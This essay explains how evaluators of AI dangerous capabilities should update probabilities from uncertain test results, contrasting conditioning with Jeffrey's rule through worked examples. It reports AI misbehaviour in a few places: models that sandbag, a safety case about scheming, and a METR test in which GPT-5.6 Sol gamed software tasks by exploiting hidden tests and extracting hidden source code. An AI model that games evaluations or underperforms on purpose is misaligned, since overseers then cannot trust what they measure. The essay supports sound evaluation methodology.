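# Hard and soft evidence in Bayesian updating on AI capability evaluations

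## What an evaluation records and what is inferred from it

Bayesian updating is the practice of assigning a probability to a hypothesis and revising it by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities can use it to decide how far a test result should change the probability that a model has such an ability. The textbook rule assumes that the evidence is certain, but evidence from AI evaluations often is not. A model may be logged as "fail" because it lacks the ability, but also because it refused, a tool broke or the testers set the time limit too low. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several rules for uncertain evidence, and these can lead to different probabilities from the same report.

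### From the log to the capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help cause serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives assistance with cyberattacks as an example, and notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

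*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm and design proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful ones, which would be dangerous to test directly. They then try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If it succeeds, that triggers some action, such as holding back the release. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the procedure also relies on an unstated assumption that if evaluators cannot get the model to do the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is therefore safe to deploy.

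That assumption combines several inferences that connect three things. The recorded result, R, is the entry in the evaluation log or report, such as "fail". The true test state, S, is whether the model would pass the test suite if evaluators drew out its full ability and scored it correctly. Nobody observes S directly. The capability hypothesis, C, is the claim that the model can carry out the specified dangerous task itself when its abilities are fully drawn out. An evaluator sees R, infers something about S, and from that infers something about C. Whether to release the model is a further question, which depends on safeguards and on who gets access.

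*Elicitation* is the effort to make a model show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the developer to using such techniques to overcome refusals and "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The reviewers gave the developer half marks on this item because the framework does not connect its methods to the effort a real attacker would put in.

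R reduces many details of an evaluation to one word, "fail". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists these details: the task, the exact version of the model, its settings, the tools and the number of tokens or queries that the testers allowed it, the prompt templates, the person or program that judged the outputs, and the metric. A different choice for any of them might have changed the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report capability tests, concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation conditions is really a claim about a testing configuration.

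### Where the inference can fail

Between R and S, most of the errors that worry evaluators make the model look weaker than it is. *Frontier Lag* cites an observation by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that models that fail when given a bare question and no tools often succeed with better elicitation. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* therefore treats scores as typically lower bounds. A motivated user with time and resources can probably get more out of a model than a standard test run does. A model may also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed this in experiments. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, notes that a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to give them. Scorers who mark every refusal as a failure therefore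 mistake the model's willingness to answer for its ability.

Evaluations can also overestimate a model's capabilities. Testers sometimes exclude failures that look spurious, such as a crashed tool, and METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that this makes the estimate too high if some of those failures were real.

The step from S to C fails for other reasons, because a proxy task is not the dangerous택 task. Barnett and Thiergart say that failure at a proxy is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is another route to the harm, a model can fail every proxy and still have the capability. They think this condition is potentially justifiable for misuse by people, provided the evaluators understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, since such a system might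 take a route that no human would.

A model can also pass without having the capability. If the test questions and answers leaked into its training data, it can reproduce them from memory. Multiple-choice formats also let models reach the right answer by shortcuts. In both cases S is true because the model did pass, but C may be false. SecureBio notes that a multiple-choice test of textbook biology measures something, but gives no clear signal about whether a model could coach a person through making a pathogen in a real laboratory.

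*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how wide the gap can be between what an evaluation records and what is inferred from it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. This one rested on the claim that the models are unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against their developers' intentions. Part of the argument concerned situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances. The reviewers found that the evidence moderately supported the narrow claim that current models do not reliably display the behaviours the evaluation suite measures, but only weakly supported the claim that the models lack the basic situational awareness that matters in deployment.

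### Performance and competence

Since Noam Chomsky's work of 1965, cognitive scientists have distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what a subject does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction without presupposing a human mind. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In an AI evaluation, R is a record of performance and C is a claim about competence. A system can perform well without competence if the answers have leaked, like a student who cheats in an exam. Poor elicitation can make a competent system perform badly, like a student who knows the material but fails from nerves.

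Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost only to discount successes. They collect cases in which a failure came from something other than the capacity under test. In one, Hu and Frank tested whether models track grammar by asking which of two sentences is better English, and by checking which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. The probability check often gave better results, so asking the question had added a separate difficulty. In another, Geiping and colleagues built a model that can run more or fewer internal steps before it answers. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about glow sticks that were too big for some jars. It favoured the wrong word after a few steps and the right one after more, with no change to the model or the question.

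According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a failure justifies concluding that a model lacks a capability only if there is no equally good explanation of the failure that is consistent with the model having it. The paper's example is that language models have sometimes made mistakes about the letters in the word "strawberry". A model receives text in chunks of several letters and has no direct access to the individual letters, so the mistake resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning.

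The condition is sensible but open to abuse, because an inventive person can find an excuse for any failure. Testers can check an excuse by removing the alleged cause. If they supply the missing tool or the extra steps and the model still fails, that excuse no longer applies, and the failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability.

### Bayes' rule and error rates

Bayes' rule turns judgements like these into numbers. Write P(C) for the prior, the probability of the capability before the evidence, and P(C | R) for the posterior, its probability given the recorded result. Then

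P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) / P(R),

where P(R) = P(R | C) × P(C) + P(R | not C) × P(not C). The same rule in odds form is often easier to use:

P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = [P(R | C) / P(R | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)].

The fraction in the first square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the model has the capability than if it lacks it. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of C, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

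Suppose 40 of 100 models have some capability. A test passes 30 of the 40 and fails the other 10, a false negative rate of 25 per cent. Of the 60 models without the capability, it passes 3, a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and fails 57. Somebody picks one of the 100 models at random and learns only that it failed. Of the 67 models that failed, 10 have the capability, so the probability that this one has it drops from 0.40 to 10/67, about 0.15. In odds form, the likelihood ratio is 0.25/0.95, about 0.26, which takes the odds from 40:60 to 10:57. If the model had passed, the ratio would have been 0.75/0.05 = 15 and the probability 30/33, about 0.91.

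On this test, a pass multiplies the odds by 15, while a fail divides them by less than 4. A pass is plausibly stronger evidence than a fail on dangerous-capability tests too. A pass shows that at least one route to the answer exists, while a failure is evidence only about the routes the testers tried. A pass also has few rival explanations, which testers can check by reading the transcript or writing new questions, but there is no obvious limit to what might have held a model back when it fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which also measures evidence by how far it moves the odds, finds an extreme form of this asymmetry in tests for rare harmful outputs. As the harm becomes rarer, a clean record provides less evidence, but a single harmful output still counts.

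These are not general rules, because they depend on the two error rates. If the answers to a test have leaked, a pass is weak evidence of the capacity being tested, while a failure by a model that has seen the answers is fairly strong evidence that it lacks that capacity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly warns against inferring a capacity from one success or its absence from one failure.

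### A report of "fail"

Suppose that an evaluator, before any testing, gives C a probability of 0.20. She judges that a model with the capability would pass the suite, under full elicitation and correct scoring, with probability 0.9. For a model without the capability she puts that probability at 0.1. The overall probability of a true pass is then P(S) = 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.26. Spread over the four possible combinations, her probabilities are these:

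| | S (would truly pass) | not S (would truly fail) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (has the capability) | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| not C (lacks it) | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

On her figures, the step from S to C is symmetric, because a true pass would multiply the odds of C by 9 and a true failure would divide them by 9. Any asymmetry must arise between R and S.

The evaluation result is "fail", and someone on the team says it is "80 per cent reliable". What should the probability of C be now?

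How an evaluator should update on a result depends on what kind of evidence she takes herself to have. Hard evidence is a proposition that gets probability 1 once someone learns it. Soft evidence is a new probability below 1 for a proposition, which one uses to revise other probabilities by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule. Virtual evidence, an idea of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is an uncertain observation that one enters as a ratio of likelihoods, as if it were a report with known error rates. *Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences* (Peng, Zhang and Pan, 2010) calls soft evidence "evidence of uncertainty" and virtual evidence "evidence with uncertainty". *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) illustrates virtual evidence with a medical test that is known to err.

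The colleague's remark fits more than one of these. Assuming he is talking about S rather than C, he may mean that the team, given the log, should assign probability 0.80 to the model's truly failing the suite. Or he may mean that the procedure records the true state correctly in 80 per cent of cases, both for models that would pass and for models that would fail. The first reading gives the team's final belief about S, while the second gives only how strongly the report should shift that belief from wherever it started.

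Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, treat interpreting such informal statements as a problem in its own right. The problem also arises outside casual talk. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, give the example of a physics experiment in which someone times a falling ball to estimate gravity and writes down 0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05. This can describe either the spread of the true time around 0.5 or how far a measured time, here 0.5, tends to scatter around the true one. They regard both readings as valid and show that choosing the wrong one can change the inference a great deal.

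Even specialists conflate the readings. Peng and colleagues introduce virtual evidence as a belief of probability p that a claimed observation is correct, then write the likelihood ratio as p to 1 − p. That ratio matches the belief only if the two possibilities were equally probable beforehand. In the evaluator's case they were not, since a true failure had a probability of 0.74 before the test began and the alternative had 0.26.

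## Treating the finding as certain

An evaluator can avoid the argument over what "80 per cent reliable" means by conditioning on something she knows for certain. Once she has learned a proposition E, her new P(C) is her old P(C | E). There are good reasons to want this kind of evidence, but they justify certainty only about the log entry, and she can easily become certain about the model as well.

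### The case for certainties

One practical reason to treat the finding as certain is that people who disagree about whether a model has a capability can still open the same log and agree that the entry is "fail", and a third person can check their reading. If the test later turns out to fail capable models more often than anyone thought, the entry stays the same and everyone can recompute from it. If a team publishes only its confidence that the model truly failed, say 0.80, that figure is much less useful to outsiders because it combines the log with the team's prior and its opinion of the test.

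The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave a more general reason in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). A claim is probable only in relation to some evidence. If the evaluator thinks that a true failure is probable, one can ask on what grounds, and she will point to the log. If the log entry is itself only probable, one can ask again. Lewis held that the questions must end at something certain, or nothing would be probable at all. (Richard Jeffrey, whose rule for soft evidence drops the requirement, denied this.)

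Lewis took the certainties to be about how things appear, for example that one seems to be reading the word "fail", and not about physical objects. By that standard, even the content of the log entry is an inference, though a very safe one. The evaluator can nearly eliminate the risk that she misread the screen or opened the wrong file by looking again, but this does not reduce the risk that the testers set the time limit too low.

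Another argument uses betting to try to show that anyone who plans to depart from Bayes' rule can be led into a sure loss. David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Suppose again that 67 of 100 models fail a test, and that 10 of those 67 have the capability. Someone who knows these figures should think $10 a fair price for a ticket on a model picked at random. The ticket pays $67 if the model fails the test but has the capability, and returns the $10 if the model passes.

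Suppose that he plans to overreact to a "fail" and drop to 5/67, about 0.07, instead of 10/67. A bookmaker who knows this sells him the ticket for $10. If the model fails, he thinks the ticket is worth only $5 and sells it back for that, losing $5. If the model passes, he gets his $10 back. The bookmaker also offers him a side bet that wins him $1.65 if the model fails and loses him $3.35 if it passes. He should think this fair, since 67 × 1.65 = 33 × 3.35. With both bets, he loses $3.35 whether the model passes or fails. If he had planned to move to 10/67, the ticket would have kept its price after a "fail", and the bookmaker could not have guaranteed him a loss this way.

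The refund and the side bet both depend on whether the model passed or failed, so somebody has to establish which it did. Nobody has to establish whether the model has the capability, because the bookmaker buys the ticket back. Establishing that the model failed is easy if "failed" means that the log entry is "fail", but impossible if it refers to S, which nobody observes. The betting argument therefore gives the evaluator a reason to condition on R once she has read it, but no reason to treat an unobserved S as settled.

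### Mistaking the log entry for the true result

"Treating the result as certain" can mean two things. A careful evaluator gives probability 1 to "the log entry is 'fail'" and then asks how probable that entry was with the capability and without it. This conditions on the report and accounts for its error rates. A careless evaluator gives probability 1 to "the model cannot pass", and so conditions on a claim about the model instead of on the report.

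In the running example, her probability for a true failure was 0.74, of which 0.02 belonged to a model with the capability. If she treats the true failure as known, she gets

P(C | not S) = 0.02 / 0.74 = 0.027.

The probability of the capability drops from 0.2 to about 0.027. The arithmetic is correct, and this would be the right answer if she knew that the model would fail. But she has only the log, and she has reduced the probability of a true pass from 0.26 to zero without any argument. That 0.26 included 0.18 for a model that has the capability and would show it if properly tested.

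A 4 per cent doubt about the log, which many people would round away, doubles the probability of a dangerous capability here. On her figures, a model that would truly pass has the capability with probability 0.18/0.26, or 0.69. Suppose that after reading the log she is 96 per cent sure that the model would truly fail, and that the log is evidence about the capability only through the true result. The probability of C is then 0.96 × 0.027 + 0.04 × 0.69, or about 0.054, compared with 0.027 if she were certain that the model would truly fail.

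The mistake is also hard to undo. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability, so a proposition with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever evidence comes later. Suppose a colleague finds the next day that a tool had crashed in half the runs. The careful evaluator can update on this, and a true pass becomes more probable again. The careless evaluator has to discard her earlier update and return to her prior, which is sensible but not something conditioning allows.

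Lawyers have long dealt with the same confusion. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (Schum and Martin, 1982) analyses how jurors should reason from testimony. If a witness testifies that the defendant was at the scene of the crime, a juror must first judge whether the defendant was there, given the witness's credibility, and then judge how strongly his presence points to guilt. Schum and Martin use separate symbols for the event and the testimony about it, and complain that failure to distinguish the two "has caused no end of difficulties" in earlier studies of witnesses.

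The log entry corresponds to the testimony, S to the defendant's presence, and C to his guilt. Schum and Martin also describe longer chains, as when the witness saw only the defendant's car. An AI evaluation has an extra link like this when a second model grades the answers and the log records only the grade. They also note that if a first witness is perfectly credible, a second witness to the same event usually adds nothing. An evaluator who takes one "fail" as settling S would have to consider a rerun of the test pointless, even though she might learn from it that the first entry was wrong.

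### How people use unreliable reports

Psychologists have tested whether people reason in this way. Edwards (1970), in *Progress Report No. 3*, describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which participants saw an item of data that bore on an intermediate state, which in turn bore on the hypothesis, as R bears on S and S on C. Their final odds were too extreme. To find out why, the researchers varied the probabilities connected with the less likely intermediate states. This changed the correct answer, but almost none of the participants responded to the change.

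Edwards concluded that people pick the most likely intermediate state, work out what would follow if it were true, and then hedge a little, but do not ask what would follow if a different state were true. Psychologists came to call this a best guess. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) uses the term. In another Michigan experiment, the experimenter warned participants that he might lie about what he had drawn from a population. They consistently revised their odds by more than Bayes' rule allows, as if they were too sure of what he had drawn.

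Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, measured how far people discount a report when they know how reliable its source is. He gave 22 American soldiers problems about two urns. One urn held mostly red balls and the other mostly blue, in mirrored proportions ranging from 75:25 to 95:5. In each problem, one of five agents reported the colours of a sample from one urn. Four of the agents sometimes lied, telling the truth 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and the fifth always told the truth. The soldiers had to name the likelier urn and state the odds in its favour.

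The soldiers almost never named the wrong urn, but their odds did not follow Bayes' rule. Of the 21 whose answers Johnson analysed, 20 told him they had multiplied by the agent's reliability. Their answers fitted this account. He multiplied each man's odds for the truthful agent by the lying agent's reliability and compared the product with the odds the man gave for the lying agent. The average correlation was 0.80, against 0.31 for the odds from Bayes' rule.

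Multiplying the odds by the source's reliability can give badly wrong results. Suppose the urns are 90:10 and an agent who is right 80 per cent of the time reports one red ball. If the report were true, the odds for the mostly red urn would be 9 to 1, and the soldiers' rule reduces them to 7.2 to 1. The agent would report red with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the ball came from the mostly red urn, and with probability 0.26 if it came from the other, so the correct odds are only about 2.8 to 1. An agent who is right half the time provides no information about the colour, yet the rule would still give 4.5 to 1.

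The soldiers' errors were milder than this because they also erred in the opposite direction. With a truthful agent, their odds were generally too low, a common finding that psychologists call conservatism, and this partly cancelled the first error. Their odds were mostly too low when the source was good, and generally too high only when it was 60 per cent reliable. Johnson therefore found that people discount a probable report rather than treat it as true, but that they do so without considering what would follow if it were false.

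Other experiments found more overconfidence. Johnson cites two by Schum, DuCharme and DePitts, who flashed items so briefly that people could not be sure what they had seen. People overrated these items, and the more an item would have proved if seen clearly, the more they overrated it. Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, had 18 soldiers judge what type of division an unidentified unit was. Some problems gave information about the division itself, and others only about a battalion or a company. The more steps there were between the information and the answer, the more extreme the soldiers' estimates were compared with the correct ones.

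An evaluator who followed the soldiers' rule would do little better than one who ignored the log's unreliability. If the model truly failed, the odds against the capability are 36 to 1, so the probability that it has the capability is 0.027. Multiplying these odds by 0.8 gives 28.8 to 1, which raises the probability only to 0.034. The evaluator would think she had allowed for the 80 per cent, but she would have left out the case in which the model would truly pass, where the probability of the capability is 0.69.

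These studies used small groups of people solving puzzles with stated probabilities, and Johnson wanted tests on more realistic tasks. The researchers' remedy is easy enough to adopt anyway. The Michigan team asked people separately what they would conclude if each intermediate state were true and how probable each state was, then had a computer combine the answers. The results were nearly optimal. Schum and Martin found that people who weighed a large body of evidence in their heads sometimes treated contradictory testimony as if it agreed and counted redundant testimony twice. They stopped doing so when asked about the same evidence in fine detail. For a capability test, this means writing down the probability of C given a true pass, the probability of C given a true failure, and the probabilities of a true pass and a true failure given the log, then letting a spreadsheet combine them.

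### When a success is nearly certain evidence

Certainty is less of an exaggeration when the model succeeds, since one genuine performance of the dangerous task proves C. In the running example, however, a true pass raises the probability of C only to 0.69, because the suite is a proxy that some models without the capability would pass. To get close to 1, she needs to test the dangerous task itself, or a task that no model could do without the capability. If a model breaks into a realistic test network without help, it can almost certainly break into networks of that kind.

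The evaluator must also rule out a spurious success. Reproducing the success helps only if the new attempt changes whatever might have gone wrong. New questions rule out memorised answers, a rebuilt test environment rules out a leak in the old one, and a second team may catch a scoring error. Ten more successes in the same leaky environment would add almost no evidence. Once a success has survived such checks, whether she gives the finding a probability of 0.99 or 1 hardly matters for most purposes, though 0.99 leaves her able to change her mind.

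Current models do produce spurious successes. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) published a test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A scorer who looked only at the final answers could have counted both as successes.

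### One set of runs, three results

This behaviour was common enough to spoil the measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the suite as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR summarises a model's performance on the suite as a 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can run without stopping.

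METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It therefore calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
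|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both from the rival company Anthropic, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

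Each treatment has a fault. If METR counts cheating as success, it credits the model with work that the model did not do. If it discards those runs, it has no data left for several of the long tasks that are most informative. If it counts cheating as failure, which seems the most natural choice, it may fail a model that could have done the work honestly. "Fail" in such a run means only that the model broke the rules, so S is still open. An evaluator who concluded from that entry that the model cannot do the task would be making the mistake that gave 0.027, with even less justification.

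The case also weakens the claim that the log is a neutral starting point. Even if nobody doubts which commands the model ran, "fail" is a judgement, because people decided which commands amounted to cheating and how to treat cheating. The standard method also covers only the cheating that METR detected. METR adds that the rate of cheating may depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions, so different wording might have changed the horizon with no change in the model's ability.

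Not everyone could check the record. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve the post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Readers can be certain of what METR published, but they have to take its classification of individual runs largely on trust, since the post gives only a few examples and summary figures.

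METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That seems reasonable when the main measurement has failed, although it makes the conclusion depend partly on the developer's own figures.

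An evaluator who wants to keep treating her evidence as certain after a case like this can include the scoring decision in the proposition. She can give probability 1 to "METR marked this run as a failure because the model read the hidden source code", which does not conflict with "the final answer was correct". But she must then judge how probable such a run would be from a model with the capability and from a model without it. She might find an error rate for a bare "fail" in past tests, but she will probably have to estimate one herself for a failure for reading hidden source code.

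## Jeffrey's rule for a finding that is only probable

Suppose that the colleague who said "80 per cent reliable" has spent a day reading the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did during the test. He noticed a sensible plan, two odd tool errors and a lot of floundering. He is now 80 per cent sure that the model would fail the suite even with full elicitation and correct scoring. He is also certain that the log entry is "fail", but he knew that before he opened the transcripts, so it doesn't capture what he learned from them. Richard Jeffrey's rule lets people in this position use the 0.80 itself as evidence, without first identifying something they learned with certainty that would justify it.

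### Learning something without becoming certain

In Jeffrey's best-known example, which Taroni, Garbolino and Bozza (2021) quote in *Coherently updating degrees of belief*, someone inspects a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, he gives probability 0.30 to its being green, 0.30 to blue and 0.40 to violet. Afterwards, he gives them 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. He has learned something, though no colour has become certain.

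Jeffrey argues in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that people usually cannot handle such a case by conditioning on something they have become certain of, such as exactly how the cloth looked. He borrows an example from Diaconis and Zabell, in which a listener plays a record of an actor reading Shakespeare. She knows that the actor is Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks them about equally likely. As soon as she hears the voice, she is about 90 per cent sure that it is Gielgud. Definite features of the sound persuaded her, but she cannot put them into a sentence, and the sentence would be so long that she would not recognise it if somebody else wrote it out. Jeffrey sees nothing irrational in this, since people recognise their friends' faces and handwriting in the same way.

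In *Decision*, Jeffrey recalls meeting David Dinkins, the mayor of New York, on Broadway. There were police and cameramen, the man shook hands, and someone gave out Dinkins badges. By the end Jeffrey had no doubt who the man was. But the claims he could put into words were uncertain. The people in uniform, for example, might all have been actors rather than police. He had no hope of describing the sensations that had convinced him.

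Jeffrey called his view radical probabilism. Contrary to C. I. Lewis, it holds that a probability need not rest on any certainty, so the listener can start from her probability of 0.9 for Gielgud. One can use Jeffrey's rule without accepting this view. Someone who agrees with Lewis may believe that the listener was certain of something, but still want a rule like Jeffrey's for her because she cannot say what she was certain of.

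Unlike a voice, a transcript is text that anyone can copy out, so the colleague can state his evidence as the proposition that the transcripts read exactly as they do. But to condition on that proposition, he would need to know how probable those exact words were from a model with the capability and from a model without it, and nobody has such figures for thousands of lines of commands and error messages. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, similarly objects that the very detailed propositions defenders of Bayes' rule fall back on would be bafflingly complex, yet people are supposed to see in advance what each one implies.

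### The rule and the condition behind it

Write "new P" for the probabilities after the colleague has read the transcripts, and plain P for the earlier ones. Jeffrey's rule is

new P(C) = P(C | S) × new P(S) + P(C | not S) × new P(not S).

The evaluator works out how probable the capability is given a true pass and how probable it is given a true failure. She then averages the two figures, weighting each by her new probability for that outcome. If her new probability of a true failure is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

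The derivation takes two steps. Any consistent set of probabilities satisfies

new P(C) = new P(C | S) × new P(S) + new P(C | not S) × new P(not S),

in which every term is new. Now suppose that the transcripts changed the probability of S but gave no reason to change the probability of C given S, or of C given not S. Then new P(C | S) = P(C | S) and new P(C | not S) = P(C | not S), and substituting the old values gives the rule. This condition is called rigidity. Jeffrey points out that it is both necessary and sufficient for the rule to hold for every hypothesis, and that where it fails the rule has no justification.

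He illustrates rigidity with the hypothesis that the actor on the record loved the actress Vivien Leigh. Suppose the listener gives this probability 0.9 if the actor is Olivier, who married Leigh, and 0.1 if he is Gielgud. The voice gives her no reason to change either figure. Before the record starts, the hypothesis has probability 0.5. Once she is 90 per cent sure the actor is Gielgud, the probability drops to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, only because she has changed her mind about who is reading.

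Rigidity can fail if the transcripts bear on the capability in some way other than through S. For instance, the colleague might find that the model had seen the test answers in training. A true pass would then be much weaker evidence of the capability than the evaluator had assumed, so she could not keep her old P(C | S).

She could always restore rigidity by dividing the possibilities more finely. If she uses the four combinations of C and S, the probability of C given each combination is 1 or 0 and cannot change. But she would then have to assign a new probability to each combination directly, including those that contain C, so the rule would add nothing. Jeffrey describes this as starting over from scratch.

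Jeffrey also called his rule "probability kinematics", after the branch of mechanics in which engineers treat rods and gears as rigid and ignore the forces that bend them. The rule likewise treats the link between S and C as rigid, so a change in the probability of S produces a fixed change in the probability of C. Jeffrey adds in *Decision* that this rigidity holds only within rough bounds.

### A final credence of 0.80

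If the evaluator adopts her colleague's 0.80 as her own probability that the failure is genuine, the rule gives

new P(C) = 0.8 × 0.027 + 0.2 × 0.692 = 0.160.

Taroni and colleagues' derivation of the rule is easy to follow on her original table. If she has learned only how probable S is, she has no reason to favour C over not C among the cases where S is true, so she should scale the probabilities of all those cases by the same factor. The same goes for the cases where S is false. The probability of a true pass has dropped from 0.26 to 0.20, so she multiplies both entries in that column by 0.20/0.26 and both entries in the other column by 0.80/0.74.

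| | S (would truly pass) | not S (would truly fail) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (has the capability) | 0.138 | 0.022 | 0.160 |
| not C (lacks it) | 0.062 | 0.778 | 0.840 |
| Total | 0.200 | 0.800 | 1.000 |

The result is about six times the 0.027 she would get by treating the failure as certain. Most of the probability, 0.138 out of 0.160, comes from the case in which the model would truly pass. She therefore has more to gain from checking whether the failure was genuine than from refining her estimate of what a genuine failure shows. If another day with the transcripts made her 90 per cent sure that the failure was genuine, the probability of the capability would fall to 0.094. If she instead learned that no model with the capability could truly fail the suite, but remained 80 per cent sure that the failure was genuine, it would fall only to about 0.138.

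### When a probable failure raises the probability

Suppose that the colleague had come away 70 per cent sure that the failure was genuine. Then

new P(C) = 0.7 × 0.027 + 0.3 × 0.692 = 0.227.

The log entry is "fail" and an expert thinks the model probably did fail, yet the probability of the dangerous capability has risen from 0.20 to 0.227.

The arithmetic is correct. Before the test, the evaluator already gave a true failure a probability of 0.74. If she now gives it 0.70, she has become less confident that the model would fail, so the probability of the capability should rise. On her figures, any final credence in a true failure below 0.74 raises the probability of the capability, and any above 0.74 lowers it.

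This can be a reasonable response to a transcript. The colleague may have seen the model get most of the way through every task before it ran out of time, and concluded that it would have passed with another hour. In that case, the run that ended in "fail" was evidence for the capability.

More often, I suspect, a figure like 0.70 would be a mistake. An evaluator who thinks the log is 70 per cent reliable may report being "70 per cent sure" of a true failure, confusing the log's reliability with the belief she should hold after reading it and ignoring how likely a failure was to begin with. If the log is right more than half the time, both when the model would truly pass and when it would truly fail, then a "fail" entry should raise the probability of a true failure, and she should end up above 0.74.

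The old probability of S does not appear in Jeffrey's rule, so someone can apply the rule without noticing which way her opinion of S has moved. Jeffrey notes in *Decision* that the rule works even for someone who had no earlier probability for S, provided that she has a new one and knows the probability of C if S is true and if S is false.

He gives a second version of the rule that avoids this. It uses factors, meaning the number by which each probability is multiplied in the update. The factor for C is the average of the factors for S and not S, weighted by how probable each was for a model with the capability:

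factor for C = P(S | C) × factor for S + P(not S | C) × factor for not S.

If the final credence in a true failure is 0.70, the factor for a true pass is 0.30/0.26 = 1.15 and the factor for a true failure is 0.70/0.74 = 0.95. The factor for C is 0.9 × 1.15 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 1.13, which again raises the credence in C from 0.20 to 0.227. An evaluator who has to write down 0.95 for a true failure will at least see that she is treating the transcripts as evidence against a true failure.

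### Who makes the judgement

Taroni and colleagues recommend Jeffrey's rule to forensic scientists, who often have to report on evidence they could not see clearly. A scientist estimating someone's age from their wisdom teeth may have a blurred X-ray that fits two stages of development. A witness may be unsure of the colour of a suspect's hair. Taroni and colleagues complain that such cases are almost completely absent from the literature on probability in forensic science.

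Their simplest example is a blood test for a disease that affects 10 per cent of the population. The test detects 95 per cent of cases and clears 99 per cent of healthy people. After a definite positive, the probability of disease is 0.913, and after a definite negative it is 0.006. If a scientist is only 70 per cent sure that the result was positive, Jeffrey's rule gives a probability of disease of 0.7 × 0.913 + 0.3 × 0.006 = 0.641.

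In that example a positive was improbable beforehand, so being 70 per cent sure of one is strong evidence of disease. They then take a case in which the hypothesis starts at 0.80 and a positive report has a prior probability of 0.77. A scientist who is 70 per cent sure of a positive report then provides evidence against the hypothesis, because 0.70 is less than 0.77. They calculate that this multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 0.717, which lowers its probability from 0.80 to about 0.74.

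They repeat the calculation for other starting points, with the same test and the same 70 per cent. A hypothesis that starts at 0.10 rises to 0.478, one at 0.50 rises to 0.680, and one at 0.90 falls to 0.790. The figures are illustrative, not taken from casework, but they show why a court should be careful with an expert's final credence. Whether "70 per cent sure" supports the prosecution depends on what the court expected before it heard the expert. The same applies to a company that receives only "70 per cent sure" from an outside evaluator.

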